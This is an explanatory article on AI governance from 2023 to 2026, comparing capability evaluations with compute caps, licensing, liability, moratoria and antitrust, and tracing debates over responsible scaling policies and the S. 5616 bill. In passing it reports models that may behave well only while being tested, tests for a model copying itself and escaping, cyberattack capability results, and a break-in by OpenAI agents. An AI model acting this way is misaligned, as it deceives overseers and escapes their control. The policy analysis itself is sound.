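# Testing AI Models or Limiting AI Development: Evaluations, Compute Caps, Liability, Licensing and Antitrust, 2023 to 2026

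## Two approaches to dangerous AI, and the claim that one displaces the other

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, the kind behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves worry that these models could help someone build a weapon or break into critical computers, or could escape human control. One broad approach to these dangers is to test each model for dangerous abilities and impose restrictions if the tests find them. The other is to set rules for every developer, whether or not anyone has found a particular model dangerous. Such rules might cap computing power or make developers pay for any harm their models do.

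Since 2023, much of AI safety policy has relied on testing. Critics say this has drawn attention, money and political will away from rules that limit AI development. Defenders reply that such rules would not work without testing. The dispute matters for legislation because a US Congress more likely to act on AI takes office in January 2027, though the president could still veto its bills, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

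### From a test to a consequence

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, described one such test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It built a mock corporate network on which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and it estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. The mock network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. The test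 leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

A score like that doesn't commit anyone to act unless someone has decided in advance which result counts as too dangerous and what happens then. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rulebook, sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At Critical, it requires safeguards while the model is still in development. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

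OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one of the assessments behind this finding, in which Astra found flaws in a hardened web browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release and strengthened its safeguards. It also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

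The general name for this pattern is evaluation-based governance, in which binding rules or voluntary promises base restrictions on test results. *Declare and Justify*, a paper on the assumptions behind AI testing, argues that a law based on tests should require developers to justify those assumptions and should halt development if the tests show unacceptable danger.

### Measures that do not wait for a finding

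A structural measure applies whether or not anyone has detected danger in a particular model. In *The Developing Law of AI*, the legal scholar Kaminski (2023) made a related distinction between risk regulation, bans and liability. Risk regulation, in her terms, measures a risk, reduces it and accepts the remainder in exchange for the technology's benefits. Bans aim to prevent the harm altogether, and liability compensates the people who suffer it. She objected that AI law had settled early on a light form of risk regulation, which assumes that the technology will go ahead and needs only correcting. She did not think the distinction was sharp, and she wanted risk regulation to borrow from both precaution and liability.

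Five structural measures recur in the debate.

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Regulators would measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers may exceed a compute threshold, but doing so brings duties such as testing. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10²⁶ FLOP has become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny.

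Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm its model causes, however careful the developer was. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Both rules are weaker when the harm could exceed the developer's assets, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem.

Licensing means that no one may train or release certain models without official permission. Kaminski discusses a version that its proposers call "unlawfulness by default", under which a system is illegal until its developer shows that it is not harmful. A regulator could attach conditions to a licence, or withdraw it after discovering harm.

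An unconditional moratorium stops an activity from the start and ends only when stated conditions hold, whereas a conditional pause is a promise or duty to stop if a stated test result or event occurs. A conditional pause belongs with evaluation-based governance when the trigger is a test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes similar distinctions in its coding scheme, which has separate entries for absolute bans, conditional bans, moratoria and restrictions.

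Antitrust law lets governments block mergers, break up dominant firms and punish collusion. As a safety tool, it would keep control of powerful AI from concentrating in a few companies. It can also hinder safety, because agreements between AI companies to slow down together carry antitrust risk. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this risk.

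The table sets these measures beside testing, each in its pure form. Real bills mix them.

| Measure | What a regulator must know before it acts | Before or after harm | Who bears the burden of proof | Cost if the danger proves unreal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with thresholds | Whether this model can do a specified dangerous thing | Before, if the tests precede release or internal use | Usually whoever runs the tests must show danger | The price of the tests, and little more |
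| Compute cap | How much computation a training run uses and who controls the chips | Before | No one has to prove danger in a given model; lawmakers settle that when they pick the number | Every useful model that developers would have trained above the cap |
| Strict liability | Nothing in advance; a court must later find harm and its cause | After, though the prospect of paying may change conduct earlier | The injured person must prove harm and causation, but not carelessness | Small in damages; some cost in insurance and excess caution |
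| Licensing | What evidence should earn permission | Before | The developer | Delay and paperwork for every applicant, which small firms feel most |
| Moratorium | A definition of the banned activity and a way to detect it | Before | Whoever wants to lift it | All the benefits of the halted work, for as long as the halt lasts |
| Antitrust | Who controls which markets, and what a deal would do to competition | Before a merger; after the fact for misconduct | Usually the competition authority; a flat merger ban would relieve it of the task | Lost economies of scale |

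Some of these entries are disputed. Computing power appeals to regulators because they can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, which they cannot do with a model's abilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds this reasoning in a growing number of proposals. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that a compute figure is an unstable substitute for defining and testing dangerous uses. Moratoria are hard to define. Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process of building AI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a programmer who uses an AI coding tool to tidy up a training pipeline would break such a law.

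The last column largely explains why testing is popular. If the danger is imaginary, a government that chose tests has lost very little, while one that chose a moratorium may have given up a great deal. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a varied group of policymakers and researchers who mostly want to avoid highly committal policy until they have compelling evidence. But the column leaves out the opposite error, in which the danger is real and the tests miss it. In that case, choosing tests does more harm than a moratorium would have.

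A government can both test AI models and limit AI development. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would require testing and let a regulator ban the release of a model found too dangerous (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the same plan includes a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors. The dispute is over whether one approach displaces the other in practice, when time, money and votes are limited.

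### Three versions of the crowding-out claim

The crowding-out claim is that effort spent on testing makes governments less likely to adopt structural measures. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations divert effort and resources from passing laws, that they relieve companies of the burden of proof, and that testers' silence about extinction reassures people. One of these arguments can be wrong while the others are right, so it helps to assess each separately.

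The political version of the claim is that a legislature under pressure to act on AI can fund a testing institute, tell voters that it has acted, and leave the harder measures alone. Testing suits this purpose because few people object to it. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that testing has succeeded partly because it seems scientifically neutral, is palatable in principle to every camp in AI politics, and places little burden on industry as long as the requirements stay modest.

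If the political version is right, proposals for caps, licences and liability should lose support after a government sets up testing, and their opponents should cite the existing tests as a reason to vote no. Other things being equal, governments without a testing body should also be more willing to pass binding rules, but other things are seldom equal. A government that never wanted binding rules may set up a testing institute because it is the mildest step available, in which case the institute has not displaced any rules. The reasons wavering lawmakers gave are therefore better evidence than a count of which countries have institutes and which have laws.

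The material version of the claim depends only on a shortage of money and skilled people, not on lawmakers being complacent. In this version, every grant to a testing organisation uses money that could have gone to a campaign or a team of legislative drafters. The essay calls evaluations the primary project for people who want to work between technical research and policy, and it urges funders and staff to move to public advocacy, naming ControlAI as one option.

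The material version of the claim predicts that groups working on structural measures stagnate, or grow more slowly than they otherwise would, while testing budgets rise, and that money and staff leaving evaluations move to advocacy. Both predictions depend on how easily money and staff can move between the two kinds of work. A donor can redirect a grant quickly, but an engineer who builds mock corporate networks may be of little use in drafting a liability statute. A government that closed its testing institute would be unlikely to give the savings to groups lobbying it for a moratorium. The material version therefore looks strongest for philanthropic money and weakest for public budgets.

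The evidential version is about the burden of proof. Where restrictions wait on a test result, a model goes ahead unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. The essay argues that developers should instead have to show that their work is safe. Its argument is stronger because a clean result proves less than it seems to. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The AI Security Institute expected Mythos Preview to do better on its mock networks with a larger computing budget than the test allowed. Kaminski gives an older example of the same mistake. Nuclear regulators acted as though buried waste could not escape, although they did not know this, and the rock turned out to have fractures that let water through.

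If this version is right, companies and officials will treat clean results as permission to proceed, and will impose restrictions when tests find a danger but hardly ever because they don't know whether there is one. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra before it had a firm finding, which is some evidence against this version. The evidence is weak because the rule OpenAI followed was its own, and the company had already paused some training after a break-in by other OpenAI agents in July.

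One reader commenting on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* observed that in common-law countries the public already has to make the case for regulating anything. A developer could also release an untested model. Compared with that starting point, a duty to test adds to the developer's obligations. Testing shifts the burden onto the public only when compared with a rule, such as a licence, that would otherwise have placed it on the developer. The evidential version of the claim therefore needs some reason to think that such a rule was achievable.

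### The claim that testing comes first

Defenders of testing hold that tests supply the evidence and institutions that structural rules need. Another reply to the essay calls regulation a chicken-and-egg problem because legislators struggle to pass a rule before anyone has worked out the technical details of implementing it. If testers already exist, a legislature only has to make their work compulsory. Even *The LLM Mirage*, which prefers testing to compute thresholds, concedes that developers can optimise against a benchmark and that a central testing body can become a bottleneck. Defenders can accept both points and still argue that a flawed test gives a legislature more to build on than no test.

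Defenders of testing favour the precedent of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose powers grew by stages. Congress did not require manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe until 1962. The reader who raised this example credited earlier, weaker regulation with laying the groundwork, but also said that Congress acted only after public outcry over a disaster. Critics of testing can cite the role of the outcry as easily as defenders can cite the role of the earlier regulation.

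If the defenders are right, binding rules should come sooner where testing is well established, and those rules should cite test findings and take over the testers' methods and staff. Rules without that groundwork should stall over definitions or prove unenforceable. The answer may well differ by measure, since a licensing office needs some way to judge applications, while a court applying strict liability can wait for the harm. The order of events doesn't settle much, because critics also expect the tests to come first. Better evidence is whether lawmakers later made a voluntary test compulsory and attached a penalty, or left it voluntary and cited it when they voted down a stronger measure.

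## 2023: stop if a test finds danger, or stop regardless

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

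The institute objected to a race in which labs built systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It did not claim that a test had shown GPT-4 or its successor to be dangerous. During the pause, the labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". In the letter, the institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm, so it treated auditing and structural measures as parts of one programme. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it added that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

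The labs kept training models. The letter hadn't specified how to tell whether an unfinished model was "more powerful than GPT-4", or what should happen if the protocols weren't ready after six months.

Two months later, Bengio and 20 other researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits proposed basing the decision to stop on test results. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) called for developers to test both what a model can do and whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. The paper focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller models and forecast what the larger one could do. The developer would test again at intervals during the run, and sufficiently worrying results would justify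 a delay or a pause.

Shevlane and colleagues called testing necessary but not sufficient. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason in steps made it much more capable, so an early test would have underrated it. A model that recognises a test might also behave well until the test is over. Shevlane and colleagues warned that too much faith in the results could lead developers to release dangerous models.

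In September 2023, Anthropic and ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR, turned the idea into a company promise called a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a developer states which abilities it can handle with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until the protections improved. Anthropic published its own policy on 19 September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

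### How a conditional pause works

Several developers have written thresholds for biological weapons, for example. The developer starts with a threat model, a description of how the harm would happen. In this case, someone with modest scientific training uses an AI model to make and release a pathogen.

It then sets its threshold at the level of ability that would make that story plausible. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (Campos, 2023) quotes one such threshold from ARC Evals. A model crosses it if most people with any life-sciences degree could use the model to develop a bioweapon about as effectively as people with specialised doctorates can without it.

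Testers have to estimate this without anyone making a weapon. They can ask the model questions or measure whether it helps volunteers with harmless laboratory work. They also have to draw out abilities that the model doesn't show at first, by retraining it on relevant material or prompting it in many ways.

Models improve between tests, and users find new ways to get more out of them after release, so the developer needs a safety margin. Suppose a score of 80 on some test marks the danger threshold. A developer that waits for that score may act too late. If training could add 15 points before the next test, and better prompting could add 10 after release, the developer has to set its warning level at 55. The margin depends on estimates of these gains, and Shevlane and colleagues noted that some abilities appear only at larger scale, which makes the next jump hard to predict.

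Once a test finds danger, the developer needs safeguards in place. Anthropic's were filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer stops until they work. It may have to stop training as well as release, because a thief can use an unreleased model.

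Anthropic went through most of this sequence once. In May 2025 it activated its third safety level, which included these filters and security measures, for models that might help with biological weapons. The cost was reasonable, so the rule led to better safeguards but no lasting stop. Anthropic had left the safeguards required for the fourth level and above largely undefined, so there was no condition for resuming work on the models most likely to trigger a stop.

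### The dispute of October 2023

*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) made the most ambitious case for the new policies. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued that the campaign for a pause lacked a concrete demand. He wrote that anyone who wanted a pause presumably had some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into scaling policies. Under his plan, companies would adopt the policies first and governments would then make them compulsory. He thought companies would agree more readily to give up future gains than present ones, and that early successes would build influence for stricter rules.

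*We're not ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) supported the policies but took a much darker view of the situation. Karnofsky worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) between 10 and 90 percent if such AI arrived soon. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause now, halting chip production and work on better algorithms as well as larger models. But many people thought the danger was distant or exaggerated, and some of them might still agree to stop under stated conditions.

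Campos, who worked on AI standards and had spent several months studying safety rules in dangerous industries, thought the policies would do harm by making an unmanaged risk look managed. In a reply to Karnofsky, Campos said the policies were a good compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky.

Much of the disagreement was about the burden of proof. Campos wanted developers to show that risk was below an agreed level, and to count "we don't know" as a failure. His model was nuclear power, where the US regulator requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical core damage rate of one in 10,000 years. He criticized Anthropic for calling some dangers "unlikely" without saying whether it meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He also asked why the bioweapon threshold should fall where most life-sciences graduates could do the work, and whether it would be acceptable if only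 a tenth of them could. Neither question can be answered without a stated tolerance for risk.

He also asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual chance that a model at Anthropic's third safety level would cause human extinction. Some estimates exceeded 1 percent, and the highest was 5 percent. An informal poll is poor evidence of the actual risk, but it does show how much risk people who took the danger seriously could mean by "unlikely".

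His standard is hard to apply to AI, as he partly acknowledged. Engineers can defend a probability for a reactor because they understand how reactors fail, but nobody understands AI models nearly as well. If a developer must prove a figure that nobody can yet prove before it proceeds, the rule amounts to an unconditional moratorium. Campos would have accepted expert forecasts instead, as the nuclear industry did when it understood its own accidents poorly, but a developer could then meet the standard with poorly supported estimates. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) later developed this approach in more detail. A developer describes a harmful scenario, sets a maximum probability for it, and derives test thresholds and safeguards from that number before training ends. It still has to run capability tests, but it must also state how much risk each threshold allows.

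Hubinger proposed requiring stronger evidence of safety as models grew more capable. For weak models, tests showing that the model lacked some ability would be enough. For a model that might be able to take control from people, the developer could not scale further until it showed that it understood the model's workings well enough to rule out deception. The plan relied on capability tests to show when the stricter requirement should apply, and Hubinger wrote that careful work could make such tests reliable. David Krueger, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed in a comment on the post, because new ways of drawing out abilities arrive unpredictably and a model with tools can do far more than the model alone. Hubinger conceded that his claim had probably been too strong, but argued that such techniques added little compared with larger models, and that step-by-step reasoning barely helped on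 most tasks. His last point did not hold up for long, as leading developers from late 2024 greatly improved their models by training them to reason in steps.

### Promises made under competition

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute raised a different objection to Hubinger's plan, under which a company pauses until it believes its model is safe. He argued that the same pressures that made the company race would discourage it from pausing and, once it had paused, encourage it to decide quickly that the problem was solved. Aguirre wanted outside bodies to make that decision, so that developers would have to convince them before proceeding.

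Campos had found that the policies themselves made allowances for competitive pressure. ARC Evals' proposal included what he called the "white knight clause", which let a company continue with a dangerous system if it feared that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. Anthropic had adopted a weaker version. Campos pointed out that every leading lab has some argument that the world is better off if it stays ahead, so any of them could invoke the clause.

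Hubinger's defence was that governments would step in. He thought they were good at dealing with an industry when 80 percent of it had accepted a standard and the rest had not. Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop and promote the policies, also wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation. The main defenders of scaling policies agreed with their critics that a company's promise was not enough, but disagreed with them about whether it would make a law more likely.

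Karnofsky saw a danger that governments could treat the industry's policies as sufficient and hold back from anything stricter. This is the political version of the crowding-out claim, and Karnofsky, who supported the policies, raised it two and a half years before *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*. He thought the risk was fairly low. If the public wanted strict rules, he expected lawmakers to treat the policies as a minimum. If it didn't, he thought a conditional pause was better than nothing.

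Competition can also undermine an unconditional pause. Karnofsky worried about a "partial pause", in which some countries stop and researchers move to others, or in which a ban covers large training runs while algorithms and chips keep improving. Progress after such a ban ended could be much faster than if it had never existed. He thought it would be bad to impose a pause by executive orders that the next administration would probably cancel. He thought a US law against training beyond the current scale would probably be good, even without foreign agreement, because of the signal it would send, but he had very low confidence in this. Such a law would be more durable than executive orders. It would also bind every domestic competitor at once, and repealing it would be harder than revising a company policy.

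### Ending a stop

Hubinger's best argument against the pause campaign was that its supporters could not say when the pause would end. When some readers answered that they would happily defend six months, he asked what would happen after that. One reader suggested resuming when scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction, but added that the demand had to stay vague because nobody could yet turn this condition into a benchmark. Aguirre required an affirmative demonstration of safety and did not presume that one would ever come.

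These are real conditions for lifting a stop, but the people who wanted a pause had not said who would judge whether the world had met them. Karnofsky accepted that a demanding condition might make it right to pause for decades, or to spend decades taking small steps forward with a pause after each.

Hubinger's alternative had the same gap at a later point. His final requirement was a test of whether developers understood their models, and he wrote that nobody knew how to build one. He wanted scaling policies to contain "an explicitly empty hole" for researchers to fill in later. If they never filled it, a strong enough model would trigger a stop with no way to end it. Neither side could specify how the longest stop would end, but they disagreed over whether to stop immediately or keep building until a test result called for it. Waiting makes sense if tests are likely to show the need to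 stop in time, which Krueger doubted, and if developers are likely to comply, which Aguirre and Campos doubted.

### What became of Anthropic's promise

Anthropic weakened its promise in stages. Under its original policy, danger from other companies' models did not make danger from its own acceptable. The second version, from October 2024, said that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without adequate protection. A reader revisiting *RSPs are pauses done right* compared the two passages and quoted a later interview in which Karnofsky said that a promise to pause regardless of what others did "was never the intent".

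Anthropic's main promise was still firm in May 2025. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more demanding safety standards are now in the industry list, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, Anthropic says it aims to meet the industry standards when it is confident that other relevant developers are meeting them too. The appendix was still in version 3.4, of July 2026.

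The company gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. This is the white knight argument, which was previously an exception to the policy and is now its basis. The argument may be correct, but it would justify continuing at almost any level of danger, as long as some rival was less careful.

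In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also reported that its tests had not settled how dangerous its models were. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported to settle the matter also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had turned on its safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

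Anthropic's remaining reasons were that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections that the higher safety levels called for. One of these was security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had judged "currently not possible".

The first step of Hubinger's plan succeeded, as other companies copied the policies. Some governments now require developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success. But the most important step failed, because no government turned the promise to stop into a general law. The episode gives limited support to the claim that testing displaces regulation, since Anthropic blamed the political climate and weak evidence, not lawmakers who thought the companies were already handling the problem. However, Anthropic was explaining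 why it had withdrawn a promise, so it had a strong motive to blame something outside the company. Its account of the tests is more damaging to the defenders of testing, because it goes against the company's interest in having its evaluations taken seriously.

Commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. Karnofsky, who had by then joined the company, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He granted that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now release models whenever it was satisfied with its own arguments. He still thought it better for Anthropic to back out openly than to break its commitments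 silently later.

The new version, 3.0, also adopted some of what Campos had asked for in 2023. It roughly follows his advice that companies state plainly which measures they would take alone, which they believe would be sufficient, and what they would do if everyone else agreed. It also calls for developers to make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe, which puts the burden of proof on them, as he wanted. But Anthropic judges its own arguments for now, with outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances. The company writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. The companies that halted some work later in 2026 also decided for themselves when to resume.

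### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025, four months before Anthropic withdrew its pledge, the Future of Life Institute made a different demand from that of its 2023 letter. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (dated 22 September in the institute's own list) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the plan also had "strong public buy-in". By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter. Bills for a moratorium have since been introduced in Congress.

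The statement addresses Hubinger's complaint more directly than the letter did, because it sets conditions for ending the ban instead of an arbitrary six-month term. Its scientific condition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence. Its public condition, which no scaling policy contained, would let people refuse a system that every expert thought safe. Both conditions are still hard to apply, because the statement doesn't specify who decides when a consensus is broad enough or what vote or survey would count as buy-in.

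The institute also changed its request, from asking companies in 2023 to stop at the level of a product they had just released to asking them in 2025 to give up superintelligence, which did not yet exist. Hubinger had thought companies and governments would more easily accept giving up something they did not yet have. But a regulator enforcing the ban would need to judge, before a training run finished, whether it was likely to produce superintelligence, and would have to rely on tests of earlier models or on a limit such as computing power.

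## Licensing proposals from May 2023, and what a licence would be based on

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI on 16 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and take the licence away if necessary, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Under his proposal, a model would also have to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would check the results.

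Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence, and Altman agreed with him. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who studies AI, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, and an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and conceded only that some AI tools might need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast field. Altman told her that he wanted licences for the much more powerful systems that might follow, not for what current models could do. This left open how powerful a system would have to be to need a licence.

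The idea had support in both parties. The law firm Pillsbury listed the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker alongside Graham as backers of a federal AI agency. In September, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The senators did not specify any test result that would lead to a company losing its licence.

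Unlike Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley would have required licences for models that already existed. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, endorsed that choice in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. In 2024 the group published its own model bill, the Responsible Advanced AI Act. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites both the bill and the senators' framework as examples of licensing proposals.

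### The company, the training run or the release

A regulator could license a company, much as banks are licensed, and let it run its own projects within the rules. Or it could require a separate licence for each large training run or each release. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) examined these options in *Frontier AI Regulation*, two months after the hearing, but took no position on which agency should issue the licences.

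A licence to release a model resembles drug approval. The developer shows that it has met safety standards, and keeps the licence only as long as it continues to meet them. The regulator has a finished model to examine, but the danger may begin before release, if someone steals the model or the developer's own staff use it. Some developers may never release a model, and sell only what it helps them invent.

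For these reasons Anderljung and colleagues considered adding a licence for development. Before a training run, the developer might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, has assessed the risks and keeps a register of safety incidents. They cited two precedents from the United States. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections.

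They thought licensing was warranted only for the most dangerous AI work, and only where other rules seemed inadequate. They feared that requiring licences for the models of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also wanted governments to invest first in safety standards, expert staff and better tests.

### What S. 5616 required

In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

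A new office in the Commerce Department would have had a year to design a test. The office would first set a baseline for how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without such a model. The test would measure whether the model raised the risk above that baseline. The developer would run the test itself and send in the results with notice that it wanted to release the model. The office could then open a review, which it had to finish within 90 days, and could forbid the release if the developer had not reduced those risks enough. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

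Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model faced up to ten years in prison. Other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

Despite these penalties, S. 5616 was not strictly a licensing bill, because it made the review optional and prohibited a release only after the office had refused it. A developer that filed its results and received no response could go ahead, unless later regulations on timing required it to wait. The bill also set out no procedure for recalling a model that the office had allowed to be released. The office could not require tests for dangers outside the five categories, so it could have required tests of a model's ability to escape, Altman's example in 2023, only to the extent that this ability posed a cyber risk.

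Other duties in the bill did not depend on a model's test results. Developers would have had to protect their models to a government cybersecurity standard. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to check the identity of foreign customers, and owners of very large data centres would have had to report the centres' locations. At its theoretical maximum speed, a data centre at the reporting threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. The bill defined a covered model as one "accessible to users in the United States", which made it unclear whether the developer's duties would apply before release.

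### What an applicant would have to show

A regulator has to refuse some applications for the licence to mean anything, and it may refuse them because of either the model or the company. Only capability tests can show whether a model falls below a danger level and whether its safeguards work. A regulator can judge a company's security, staffing, insurance, record-keeping and shutdown plan without testing what the model can do.

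A hypothetical company, Tern, wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sell access to it online. It first applies for a licence to train. Tern hires specialists to try to steal the weights of one of its older models. They get in through a contractor's laptop, Tern fixes the weakness, and a second attempt fails. Tern names an executive who can halt training without the head of sales's approval. It buys insurance that pays up to $500 million, and it shows inspectors a searchable log of past training runs and accidents. In a drill, it cuts off every customer's access in 40 minutes. The regulator can check all of this before the new model exists, and it grants the licence.

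Deciding how much of each to demand is the hard part. Insurance of $500 million is ample if the worst the model could do is leak customer records, but far too little if it could help someone start a pandemic. Security that stops criminals may not stop a foreign intelligence service, and how hard such a service would try depends on what the model can do. The regulator can check these criteria without a capability test, but it needs some estimate of the model's abilities to set them at a sensible level.

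After training, Tern applies for a licence to release the model. It gives 300 volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Of the 100 who have only the internet, 12 succeed. Of the 100 who use the model with its safeguards off, 31 succeed, so the model fails any rule based on its abilities alone. Of the 100 who use it with the safeguards on, 14 succeed, two more than in the internet-only group.

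With groups this small, chance could shift the comparison by about nine percentage points either way. The safeguarded model might make no difference, or it might raise the success rate by as much as 11 points. Even if Tern measured the same two-point difference again, it would need nearly 1,000 volunteers in each group to rule out a rise of more than five points.

Tern's application now depends on who has the burden of proof. Under S. 5616, the office would have had to determine that the remaining risk was too high, and Tern could reply that the trial had found no clear effect. Under a drug-style licence, Tern would have to show that its safeguards worked, and that trial would not be enough. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a graded response, in which a model with some dangerous uses could go on sale with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on retraining.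 They would still block the model if the developer could not reduce severe risks "with sufficiently high confidence", so someone would have to decide how much confidence is enough.

A licence to train is therefore closer to a structural measure than a licence to release is, because the regulator can decide whether to grant it mostly from facts about the company. It also protects against fewer risks, since Tern could pass every inspection of its premises and still produce a model that helps people make weapons.

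### Whether drug-style approval suits AI

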